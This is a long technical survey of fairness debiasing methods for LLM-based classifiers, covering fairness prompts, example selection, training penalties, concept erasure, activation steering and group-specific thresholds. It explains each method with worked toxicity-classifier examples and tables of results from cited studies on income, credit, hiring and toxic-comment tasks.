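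Christian and Mazor measured how far a model's log-odds of answering "yes" moved from its blinded answer when the prompt included race and gender. For the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, the average difference was 1.34, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 79%. Telling the model not to discriminate increased the difference to 2.48, and asking it what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender increased it to 5.46. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 3.85, 4.85 and 9.24. Differences between groups mostly shrank, but the instructions also shifted the answers for everyone, and Qwen became more likely to say yes. Such a shift can raise or lower accuracy. When each model was shown the answer of a fresh copy that had read only the redacted text, both came closer to their blinded answers than they were by default.

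### One operating point or several

Most debiasing methods have a parameter λ that controls the trade-off, but a prompt has no such parameter. A developer can write a sterner instruction without knowing how much it will change the gap, or in which direction. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice in India, added the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to its prompts. This usually reduced bias in salary estimates and similar answers, but it increased bias in some models.

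An instruction therefore usually gives one operating point to compare with the unmitigated classifier, plus those reachable by randomly choosing between the two classifiers for each input.

Some methods avoid both problems by calculating the gap outside the model. Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025), in *SMITE*, process people in batches so that the method knows which groups are coming. For each person, the program finds a similar person of the same group whose label is known. It tries out sets of examples on these stand-ins and keeps the set with the lowest value of

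α × error rate + (1 − α) × parity gap

The weight α does the work of λ, with smaller values giving more weight to fairness.

### Predictions about income and credit

*Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt methods on four tasks with sex as the protected attribute. Two tasks were to predict income, on Adult and ACSIncome. One was to predict public health insurance from the same census source as ACSIncome, and one was to predict credit risk among German bank customers. The paper measures parity by dividing the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates by the higher, so 1 means parity. The toxicity classifier's ratio would be 11.5 / 31, or 0.37.

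They began with three handwritten instructions: to ignore sex completely, to give women and men the positive label at the same rate, and to give it to women slightly more often. On Adult, these helped some of the four models they tried, but no instruction worked consistently.

They then automated the search for an instruction by having an LLM write one, receive the resulting parity ratio and each sex's share of positive predictions, and try again, for 100 rounds. The classifier still applies the final instruction to one person at a time, although the search that produced it used figures for the whole population.

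Another method chose the examples in the prompt. For each person, the program picked similar people of the same sex, labelled them with the model's earlier predictions, and controlled the share of positive labels separately for women and men. A third method, soft prompt tuning, replaced words with 50 trainable vectors and penalized the parity gap during training, which does require access to the model's internals. In self-refinement, the model classified 40 people at once, compared women with men, and changed some answers if the rates differed by more than 15 points.

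The table shows results on Adult. The equalized odds ratio also equals 1 when the groups are treated alike.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Equalized odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unmitigated | 77% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Optimized instruction | 77% | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Chosen examples | 76% | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Soft prompt | 73% | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B, unmitigated | 83% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
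| Optimized instruction | 81% | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Chosen examples | 80% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Soft prompt | 75% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet, unmitigated | 79% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Self-refinement | 73% | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Mistral with chosen examples had the best result, losing three points of accuracy and coming close to parity. Several other results look worse when compared with a baseline that predicts a low income for everyone, which is about 76% accurate on Adult and has no parity gap. Self-refinement and the soft prompts were less accurate than this baseline.

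Across all four tasks and three models, optimized instructions changed accuracy by between −5 and +11 points. Accuracy rose in six of the twelve cases and fell in five. The largest gain was on German credit, where the Mixtral model went from 47% to 58%. Its accuracy with the original prompt was below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the gain probably reflects the weakness of that prompt more than the effect of debiasing on accuracy.

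Improving parity sometimes worsened equalized odds. On ACSIncome, chosen examples in the prompt raised Mistral's parity ratio from 0.86 to 0.99 but lowered its equalized odds ratio from 0.89 to 0.59. Accuracy stayed at 76%.

The method of selecting prompts also makes the results look better than they are. Cherepanova and colleagues judged accuracy on only 50 labelled examples, which gives a standard error of almost six percentage points, and they judged parity on the test set. They reason that measuring parity needs no labels, so a developer with a fixed set of applications could do the same. The parity ratio would probably be worse for later applicants, because the winning prompt scored well partly by luck.

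Among prompt methods, choosing which examples to include comes closest to providing an adjustable setting like λ. As the share of positive examples for women rose, Llama gave more women the positive label, until women received it at a higher rate than men. Randomly chosen examples showed no such trend. The method requires each person's sex at decision time, so it isn't attribute-blind.

Self-refinement depends heavily on the size of the batch. If a classifier gives 20% of each sex the positive label, the two rates in a batch of 20 women and 20 men will still differ by more than 15 points about one time in six. The model would then change answers to correct a gap that arose only by chance. Cherepanova and colleagues note that similar people may also receive different answers.

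Examples in a prompt can widen the gap between groups if nobody selects them for fairness. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), examples made the models considerably more accurate on Adult but introduced racial bias under every selection strategy tested. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels of the examples in the prompt, which substantially narrowed GPT-3.5's gaps but made its predictions worse. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares such in-context methods with classical machine learning.

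### Fairness instructions for toxic comments

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, told three small LLMs not to rely on stereotypes or biases about race, gender or religion when judging comments from two related datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. In all 18 combinations of model, dataset and attribute, accuracy rose and swapping the identity terms changed the model's scores less.

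The disparities in error rates changed less consistently. The disparity in false positive rates fell in 15 of the 18 cases, but the disparity in false negative rates (the share of toxic comments missed) rose in 11. The table shows the results for Jigsaw comments that mention Christians, Muslims or Jews. Each disparity is the sum of the three groups' distances from their average rate, in percentage points.

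| Model | Instruction | Accuracy | False positive disparity | False negative disparity | Average score change after a swap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 65.2% | 31.9 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 87.2% | 4.0 | 36.4 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 77.3% | 17.4 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 89.3% | 3.1 | 26.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 56.5% | 18.6 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 67.5% | 14.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

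With the instruction, Llama wrongly flagged harmless comments at similar rates for the three religions, but the rates at which it missed abuse were much less even. These false negative rates are noisy because they are based only on the toxic comments among the 200 per religion in the test set.

A gain of 22 points in accuracy suggests that the original prompt was poor. The models may have been flagging far too many harmless comments, and the instruction may have made them more cautious. Adding a few examples with no mention of fairness raised Llama's accuracy on the same comments to 86.8%, nearly as much as the instruction did. The instruction may therefore have helped mainly by improving a poorly tuned prompt. Atwood and colleagues also compared prompts with trained methods on toxic comments.

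The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Wang and colleagues asked the models to imagine a world without bias, accuracy again rose, but the scores of Llama and Qwen3-4B became more sensitive to swapped race or gender terms.

### Hiring studies without true labels

The income, credit and toxicity studies above measured accuracy. The hiring studies below used paired résumés, which have no true labels, so they can show that an instruction narrows a gap but not how it affects accuracy.

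*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Each model saw every résumé under 12 male and 12 female names, for two jobs and with three versions of the prompt, for a total of 43,200 requests across the five models. The models scored each candidate from 1 to 10.

Without any debiasing, female names scored 0.162 points higher on average. The researchers tried only one wording of a debiasing instruction, which told the model to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. It reduced the difference by an estimated 0.023 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021, so the instruction may have removed up to about two-fifths of the difference.

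In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested two additions to the prompt: a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion, and a request for reasons. They used 120 résumés and seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Neither addition reliably reduced bias. Their measure of bias is based on p-values, which depend on the number of résumés as well as the size of the difference, so it can't show how much an addition helped.

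Asking for reasons also made the models hire fewer candidates overall. The hiring rate fell by 15% or 26%, depending on how the résumés indicated gender, and by 40% or 34% when the prompt already contained the diversity statement. A general fall like this can look like debiasing. If a model hires 50% of women and 45% of men, and both rates fall by 40% to 30% and 27%, the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three, but the model still hires women at about 1.11 times the rate of men. Without true labels, nobody can tell whether the extra rejections were mistakes.

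An instruction that works in a simple test may fail in a realistic one. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four instructions, from a brief legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. With simple prompts, the models showed little bias. When the prompts included details about the company or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points.

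### Removing names and other signals

Hoffstedde and colleagues also used a privacy filter to replace the names with a placeholder. This removed 0.135 points of a 0.139-point difference in the models they could analyse. The remaining difference was bound to be close to zero because the filter had made the male and female versions identical. Even so, at a temperature of zero, the models gave different scores to identical prompts in 17% of pairs.

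Real résumés differ in more than the name. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer race from college affiliations in anonymized résumés, such as membership in an alumni group at Morehouse, a historically Black college. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) examines bias from subtler sociocultural markers in anonymized résumés.

Tabular data has the same problem. When Liu and colleagues removed sex from the Adult records, GPT-3.5's parity gap fell from 39.9 to 28.7 points. The model could still infer sex from columns such as relationship, where an entry like "Wife" reveals it. Deleting those columns might narrow the gap further, but marital status also helps predict income, so accuracy could fall.

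Removing names can also change the scores of all groups. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models rated the same résumés higher with names than without, and others rated them lower. If a company keeps its old cut-off after anonymizing applications, it may invite more or fewer people overall.

### How to count refusals

The filter unexpectedly caused GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests containing the placeholder, so Hoffstedde and colleagues left the model out of the redaction results. The omission would matter a great deal for accuracy, but it matters little for the paired comparison because redaction makes the two prompts identical for any model.

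Suppose a new instruction makes the toxicity classifier refuse to judge 100 toxic comments about group A, 80 of which it used to flag. Nothing else changes. The results depend on how the developer counts the refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction (no refusals) | 89.75% | 19.5 |
| Left out | 90.3% | 14.1 |
| Counted as not flagged | 85.75% | 11.5 |
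| Counted as flagged | 90.75% | 21.5 |

If refusals are left out, the instruction looks like an improvement on both measures, when it only stopped the classifier from answering some comments. The developer should score each refusal according to what happens to the input in practice. If unanswered comments stay online, accuracy fell by four points. If the platform blocks them, accuracy rose by one point and the gap widened by two. If a moderator decides, the developer should include the moderator's decisions in the accuracy of the combined system and report how often the model refused for each group. In a paired test, refusing only one of the two inputs treats them differently, so it should count as a flip.

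Gerszberg and colleagues repeated any request that content moderation rejected until they got a response, so their results apply only to systems that also retry. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reuses LLMs' answers about 2,000 comments from Civil Comments and drops the 10 of 66 models with a missing response. The remaining 56 models all judged the same comments, but the comparison excludes any model that left even one comment unanswered.

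One of the 56 models classified every comment and still gave useless answers. Its parity gap was only 0.2 points, but its accuracy was 29.5%. Since 29.4% of the comments were toxic, it had evidently labelled nearly all of them toxic.

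## Debiasing through training and internal activations

Prompt methods leave the model unchanged. A developer who can train the classifier or access its activation vectors can instead change what it learns or what information its final decision uses. Most of these methods need people's group labels only during training, so the finished classifier is attribute-blind. Many published methods come without public code. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) tried to fill this gap with a Python package of common implementations.

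### Changing the training data

Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others, so that group and label are no longer associated. A common weight for each combination of group and label is the number of examples expected if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In the toxicity example, 20% of all comments are toxic, so the expected number of toxic comments is 200 in each group. Group A has 300, so each gets a weight of 0.67, while each of group B's 100 gets a weight of 2.

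The classifier then gains nothing by treating a mention of group A as a sign of toxicity. If the base rates really differ, losing this evidence makes borderline comments harder to classify. The classifier also depends heavily on the 100 toxic comments about group B, so a wrong label among them has twice the effect. The parity gap may still barely change. If insults reveal which comments are toxic, the classifier will keep flagging more comments about group A, because more of them contain insults.

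Counterfactual data augmentation copies a training example, changes the group in the copy, and keeps the original label. Garg and colleagues tried it on toxic comments. It can reduce accuracy if the label is wrong for the new group or if the copy makes no sense, such as a census record of a male wife.

In *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) compared augmentation with unlearning, which means fine-tuning an LLM to remove stereotypes before using it for the task. They asked the model questions such as "Who are wealthy?" and trained it to give the stereotyped answer ("men") less probability and the opposite answer more. They added one penalty to keep the two probabilities close together, so that the bias didn't reverse, and another to keep the model's behaviour on unrelated questions close to the original.

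The table shows results for logistic regressions trained on vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, with sex as the protected attribute. Gaps are demographic parity gaps in percentage points.

| Method | Employment: accuracy | Gap | Adult: accuracy | Gap | German credit: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | 74.7% | 8.4 | 81.7% | 30.2 | 80.3% | 7.9 |
| Augmentation | 76.3% | 8.0 | 81.5% | 29.1 | 70.5% | 1.2 |
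| Unlearning | 75.1% | 7.1 | 82.0% | 29.9 | 80.5% | 7.3 |
| Both | 76.6% | 1.4 | 81.6% | 28.8 | 70.0% | 1.7 |

Augmentation lowered accuracy on the German credit dataset by almost ten points. About 70% of the customers in that dataset are good risks, so the augmented classifier was barely more accurate than one that approves everybody. Its parity gap may be small because it approves almost everybody too.

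According to the abstract, unlearning improves demographic parity by up to 82%, but that figure compares unlearning plus augmentation with augmentation alone on the employment task, where the gap fell from 8.0 to 1.4 points. Unlearning alone reduced the gap by 15%, from 8.4 to 7.1 points. The combination worked about as well with vectors from two other LLMs, but not when the researchers fine-tuned the LLMs themselves as classifiers, which reduced Llama's gap only from 5.1 to 5.0 points.

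Unlearning had a much larger effect on the stereotypes it targeted. On questions about poverty, the difference between Llama's probabilities for the two answers fell from 0.56 to 0.06. A model can evidently stop expressing a stereotype while its decisions about individual records change little.

### A fairness penalty in the loss

A penalty on the classifier's scores affects its decisions more directly. MinDiff, a method from Google, adds a term to the training loss that grows as the scores of two groups move apart. To narrow the gap in false positive rates, it compares scores only on truly negative cases, which here are harmless comments. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) describes a version that targets the gap in false negative rates by using truly positive cases instead.

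The first version penalized the correlation between score and group. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, replaced it with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the whole distribution of scores:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × MMD

MMD = average k(a, a′) − 2 × average k(a, b) + average k(b, b′)

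k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / l²)

Here a and a′ are scores of harmless comments about group A, and b and b′ are the same for group B. The function k measures how similar two scores are. It is 1 for equal scores and, with the length l set to 0.1, about 0.37 for scores 0.1 apart. If every harmless comment about group A scored 0.3 and every one about group B 0.2, the MMD would be 1 − 2 × 0.37 + 1 = 1.26. The MMD is zero when the two groups' scores have the same distribution.

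Prost and colleagues trained a small neural network on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, and averaged 20 runs for each value of λ. Without a penalty, the network was 84.5% accurate and had a false positive gap of 12 points. With the correlation penalty, the gap never fell below 2 points, and at the strongest setting accuracy dropped to about 65%, below the 76% from predicting a low income for everyone. The MMD penalty brought the gap below 1 point with accuracy still above 83%. They suspect that the correlation penalty matches only the mean and variance of the scores, so some of the difference between the groups remains.

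The penalty can reduce accuracy because it applies to every harmless comment's score, including scores far from the threshold. A classifier that gives all comments the same score also incurs no penalty, so a large λ can push training towards that useless result. Something similar happened when *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* tested a weighted sum of ordinary loss and an equalized odds penalty on toxic comments. Accuracy was 74.4% with equal weights and 74.1% at the second-heaviest fairness setting, but fell to 50.8%, about the level of guessing, at the heaviest. The paper's proposed method averages the training signal over many batches, because a single batch may contain nobody from a small group. Its accuracy at the heaviest setting was 69.8%, though with a larger disparity in error rates.

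MinDiff itself has had mixed results on text. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports low F1 scores for it on all but one of the datasets tested. (F1 is high only when a classifier finds most of the toxic comments and is usually right when it flags one.)

Some penalties apply to the vectors of particular words instead of the classifier's scores. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) fine-tuned LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict which human rights articles an applicant to the European Court of Human Rights had invoked. The paper drew on a psychological theory that stereotypes vary in warmth and competence, and penalized the model unless its vectors for opposite words on these dimensions pointed in clearly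 different directions.

Over five training runs with different random seeds, the average parity gap went from 14.9 to 15.6 points for gender and from 11.9 to 11.7 for ethnicity, while the average F1 score went from 0.670 to 0.656. All three changes were within the variation between seeds. With only one seed, the researchers would have reported an F1 gain of 0.014. In a separate test, using word pairs such as "man" and "woman" didn't narrow the gender gap either. The penalty depends only on word vectors, so training can lower it without changing any decisions.

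The gender comparison is weak because only 69 of the 1,000 test judgments lacked a gendered keyword. The ethnicity groups were less uneven, at 136 and 864, and gave the same null result. The penalty's one consistent effect was that the words standard explanation methods picked out as important became a poorer guide to the model's predictions.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the two-network method that Zhao and Gordon used on Adult, penalizes group information anywhere in the classifier's vectors. The classifier's loss is lower when the second network, the adversary, fails to predict the group from those vectors:

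classifier's loss = task loss − λ × adversary's loss

If the label and the group are associated, some of the information that helps the adversary also helps the classifier, and suppressing it lowers accuracy. Training can also be unstable because each network keeps adapting to the other. This instability may explain the scattered results that *FFB* reported.

Group information can remain even when an adversary fails to recover it, because the classifier may only have learned to hide it from that adversary. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) cites Elazar and Goldberg (2018), who judged adversarial methods unsuccessful at removing such information. Many researchers then turned to stopping any linear classifier from recovering the group, a narrower goal that they could guarantee.

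### Erasing the group from the vectors

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the group from the vectors, then removes the direction the classifier uses. It repeats both steps until a linear classifier can no longer predict the group. Each round also removes any other information encoded in that direction.

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) needs only one calculation. For two groups, it removes a single direction so that both groups have the same average vector, and it changes the vectors as little as possible:

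x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how their numbers vary together. Read from right to left, the formula centres the vector, rescales it so that all directions vary equally, uses P to pick out the part along which the groups' averages differ, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result from the original vector. On the data used to fit the formula, no linear classifier can then predict the group better than a constant guess.

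The trouble starts when the label and the group are correlated. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, worked out why, and the toxicity example shows the argument. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. If both groups have the same average vector, they must also have the same average score. But suppose that, before erasure, a score averages 1 for toxic comments and 0 for harmless ones in each group. Its average is then 0.3 for group A and 0.1 for group B, simply because of the base rates. To equalize the averages while keeping toxic and harmless comments one unit apart within each group, the scores have to shift:

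| | Toxic | Harmless | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A before erasure | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Group B before erasure | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Group A after erasure | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Group B after erasure | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Toxic comments about group A now score only 0.8 higher on average than harmless comments about group B, so the classifier confuses them more often. Toxic comments about group B score 1.2 higher than harmless ones about group A, which makes them easier to tell apart, but there are far fewer such pairs (70,000 compared with 270,000). If the scores follow bell curves and the AUC within each group is 0.92, then by He and colleagues' formula the AUC falls to 0.87 for the harder pairs and from 0.92 to about 0.90 overall.

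The loss grows with the correlation. He and colleagues also studied chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute to erase was a chest tube, the usual treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one. With the same AUC of 0.92 within groups, the formula gives an AUC of 0.63 for the harder pairs.

Erasure also leaves group information behind. In the table, toxic comments about group B now score higher than toxic comments about group A, so anyone who knows that a comment is toxic can partly infer the group from its score. He and colleagues proved that if the label and the group are associated, no vectors can hide the group from linear classifiers both overall and among cases with the same label without also losing their linear information about the label.

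Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the differences between groups among examples with the same label. It recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier on the X-rays had lost with LEACE. LEACE works towards demographic parity, while TC-LEACE works towards equalized odds. Neither guarantees that the corresponding gap is zero, because two groups can have the same average score and still differ in how many scores exceed the threshold.

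A better projection of the same kind doesn't avoid the loss of accuracy either. Holstege and colleagues developed SPLICE, which erases the group but preserves the covariance between the vectors and the label. They proved that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if a developer then trains a new linear classifier without regularization (a penalty on large weights), because both methods discard the same direction. With regularization, the predictions can differ. SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE in accuracy as the researchers strengthened the correlation between profession and gender in Bias in Bios and between toxicity and language in a multilingual dataset.

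The methods also differ when the final layer is not retrained. Holstege and colleagues erased occupational stereotypes from Llama 3 8B and measured how strongly the model associated "he" with stereotypically male jobs, such as plumber, and with words that are male by definition, such as "waiter". Before erasure, a one-unit rise in a word's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.98. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.88, close to the neutral value of 1. But LEACE also reduced the factor for the factual score, which reflects gender by definition, from 19.0 to 7.7, while SPLICE reduced it to 13.4.

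All these guarantees cover only linear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear classifiers can still recover the group. Removing that information too may remove more of the useful information, according to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025).

### Editing activations at run time

Steering changes an LLM's activations while it processes a text, so the LLM itself can give the less biased answer and needs no separate classifier. Karvonen and Marks used it on the hiring decisions where their fairness instructions had failed. They took prompts that signalled different groups, averaged the activations for each group and computed the direction from one average to the other. They scaled it by how much each number normally varies and set its length to one. At every layer and every token, they then moved the activation v to the midpoint between the groups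 along this direction u:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction and b is the midpoint between the groups' averages. If those averages were at 2 and 6, every activation would move to 4. Setting the position to zero instead left some models unable to give valid answers.

The directions came from artificial decision prompts, but they also worked on real résumés. In four open models, the edit reduced racial gaps in interview rates from up to 11 percentage points to below 2.5, and usually below 1. It also reduced the gaps that arose when the only clue to a candidate's race was a college affiliation. Deleting names would not have removed those gaps.

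Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple train the edit instead of computing it from averages. Their method, Direct Steering Optimization, appears in Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*. It multiplies and shifts individual activations:

h′ = h + λ(a × h + b)

Reinforcement learning finds the values of a and b. For each occupation, the program checks whether the model's answers mostly follow or mostly contradict the gender stereotype. An answer in the more common direction gets a reward of −1, and any other answer gets +1. Further terms keep the number of edited activations small and the model's outputs close to the original. The developer trains once, at λ = 1, and can later weaken the edit by lowering λ.

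### Task accuracy and general ability

Studies of steering often report how much it lowers a model's score on a general benchmark. Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. But the résumés have no true labels, so neither measure shows whether steering made the models better or worse at choosing candidates.

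Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured both kinds of drawback. In their language test, the model reads a sentence with two occupations and a pronoun and has to say which person the pronoun refers to. The stereotype gap is measured on ambiguous sentences and is the share of stereotypical answers minus the share of counter-stereotypical ones. Accuracy is measured on clear sentences. It must exclude "don't know" answers, because the accuracy and "don't know" percentages can add up to more than 100. The column for all clear sentences therefore multiplies accuracy by the share of sentences answered.

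| Model | λ | Stereotype gap (points) | "Don't know" | Accuracy when answering | Correct, all clear sentences | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | 62.0 | 13.6% | 88.5% | 76% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.6 | 21.2 | 30.2% | 99.9% | 70% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 4.1 | 45.6% | 99.7% | 54% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 53.7 | 10.9% | 97.8% | 87% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | −5.2 | 17.9% | 99.9% | 82% | 71.6% |
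| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 58.3 | 26.2% | 99.7% | 74% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 26.4 | 26.5% | 99.9% | 73% | 49.6% |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the gap fell from 62.0 to 4.1 points and accuracy appeared to rise by 11 points. But the model declined to answer almost half of the clear sentences, and the share it got right fell from 76% to 54%. The reward may have encouraged it to decline, because as defined it also gives +1 for "don't know". The model's MMLU score fell by only 2.2 points. The larger Qwen model lost much less accuracy on the clear sentences.

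The stereotype gap can also hide bias because a preference for male doctors can cancel out a preference for male nurses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore prefer the average size of the gap within each occupation, which fell from 60.4 to 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-3B.

Their tests on models that also process images show that steering can reduce task accuracy more than general ability, or the reverse. The models had to pick out, for example, the doctor from a pair of pictures. At full strength, steering reduced Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on clear cases from 92.4% to 82.8%, but its score on MMMU, a general benchmark with images, only from 40.2% to 39.7%. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, task accuracy fell by 1.7 points and the MMMU score by 5.3. Task accuracy matters most to a company that uses an LLM only to classify applications, but general ability becomes more important if the same edited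 model also answers customers' questions.

### A whole curve from one trained model

Methods with a penalty in the loss normally require a new training run for every value of λ. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, trained a single network that covers the whole range. It has two sets of weights, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for fairness, and the working network is a mixture of them:

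weights = (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂

For each batch of training data, the program draws a random α between 0 and 1, uses it to mix the two sets of weights, and minimizes the ordinary loss plus α times the parity gap. A further penalty keeps the two sets from becoming alike. After training, the developer chooses α to set the balance between accuracy and fairness, without retraining.

The researchers compared this network with 20 separately trained ones, one for each penalty weight from 0.05 to 1. On census data and photographs of celebrities, the single network's accuracy–parity curve matched that of the 20 networks in most tests. On the Adult census dataset, some of its operating points beat ordinary training on both accuracy and parity. Training the single network took 36% longer on average than training an ordinary one, so using it in place of 20 runs cuts the total training time to about a fifteenth.

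You Only Debias Once needs twice the memory because the developer has to store two sets of weights. That would be a burden for a whole LLM but hardly matters for a small classifier trained on an LLM's vectors. Han, Chen and colleagues didn't test the method on text. Direct Steering Optimization also gives several operating points after one training run, but it trains only the full-strength edit, whereas You Only Debias Once also trains the mixtures between its two sets of weights.

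## Adjusting the output

Post-processing requires only the LLM's answers, preferably as probabilities, and some examples with known labels and groups. The developer doesn't need access to the model's weights or activations. Once the scores are stored, trying another setting takes almost no computation, because the LLM doesn't have to process the texts again.

### A separate threshold for each group

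Hardt and colleagues proposed giving each group its own threshold. The toxicity classifier has so far flagged every comment that scores above 0.5. Suppose these are the comments with scores near that threshold (the numbers are again invented):

| Group | Score | Comments | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6–0.7 | 70 | 45 |
| A | 0.5–0.6 | 65 | 36 |
| B | 0.4–0.5 | 22 | 10 |
| B | 0.3–0.4 | 38 | 14 |

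Raising group A's threshold removes flags from the top two rows, and lowering group B's adds flags from the bottom two. The right thresholds depend on which gap the developer wants to close:

| Goal | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | True positive gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmitigated) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 89.75% | 19.5 | 10 | 5 |
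| Equal opportunity | 0.5 | 0.4 | 89.65% | 17.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Equalized odds | 0.6 | 0.5, plus some random decisions | 88.9% | 12.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Demographic parity | 0.7 | 0.3 | 87.8% | 0 | 41 | 6.7 |

Enforcing equal opportunity barely reduces accuracy here. With a threshold of 0.4, the classifier catches 10 more toxic comments about group B but wrongly flags 12 more harmless ones, so it makes two fewer correct decisions out of 2,000.

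Enforcing demographic parity lowers accuracy by about two points. This is a much smaller loss than from removing group A's flags at random, which left accuracy at 84.4%, because the thresholds change only the least certain decisions. But the classifier now correctly flags 94% of the toxic comments about group B and 53% of those about group A. Closing the parity gap has quadrupled the gap in true positive rates and reversed its direction.

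Equalized odds can require random decisions. With a threshold of 0.6, the classifier catches 68% of the toxic comments about group A and wrongly flags 5.9% of the harmless ones. No threshold for group B gives the same two rates, because the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments better in that group. The developer has to deliberately make the decisions about group B worse, for example by ignoring the scores of 4.4% of the comments about that group and flagging a quarter of those at random. Hardt and colleagues use two thresholds for such a group. The classifier flags every comment above the upper threshold, none below the lower one, and those in between at random with a fixed probability.

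If an LLM returns only a one-word answer, the developer has no threshold to move. The developer can still reverse a random share of the "yes" or "no" answers in each group, and Hardt and colleagues show how to calculate the best shares. But this method can't separate confident answers from borderline ones, so it usually loses more accuracy than moving a threshold would.

Hardt and colleagues used credit scoring as their example, with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. They imagined a lender who profits from a group of borrowers only if at least 82% of them repay. The lender earned 99.3% of the highest possible profit with a single threshold for everyone, 92.8% with equal opportunity, 80.2% with equalized odds and 69.8% with demographic parity. Equalized odds reduced profit because the lender had to judge every group as inaccurately as the group for which the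 scores were least informative. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because the lender bears the cost of poor predictions and can pay for better data.

Separate thresholds also work against counterfactual invariance. Suppose a comment scores 0.6 whichever group it mentions. A single threshold would give both versions the same label, but with the parity thresholds, the classifier flags the comment if it mentions group B and not if it mentions group A. Post-processing can aim at invariance instead. *CAFP* (2026) averages the model's predictions for an input and a copy with the protected attribute switched, much as Zhou and colleagues do. This removes the attribute's direct influence, but other features that signal the group can still affect the result.

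In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A company that uses an LLM to screen applicants may therefore be unable to use this method, even if it knows each applicant's group.

### Thresholds on new data

Thresholds that close a gap on one dataset may not close it on another. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's tool for group-specific thresholds to conventional classifiers in eight evaluations, including lending, criminal justice and education. The parity gap narrowed in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 points, but widened in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5 points.

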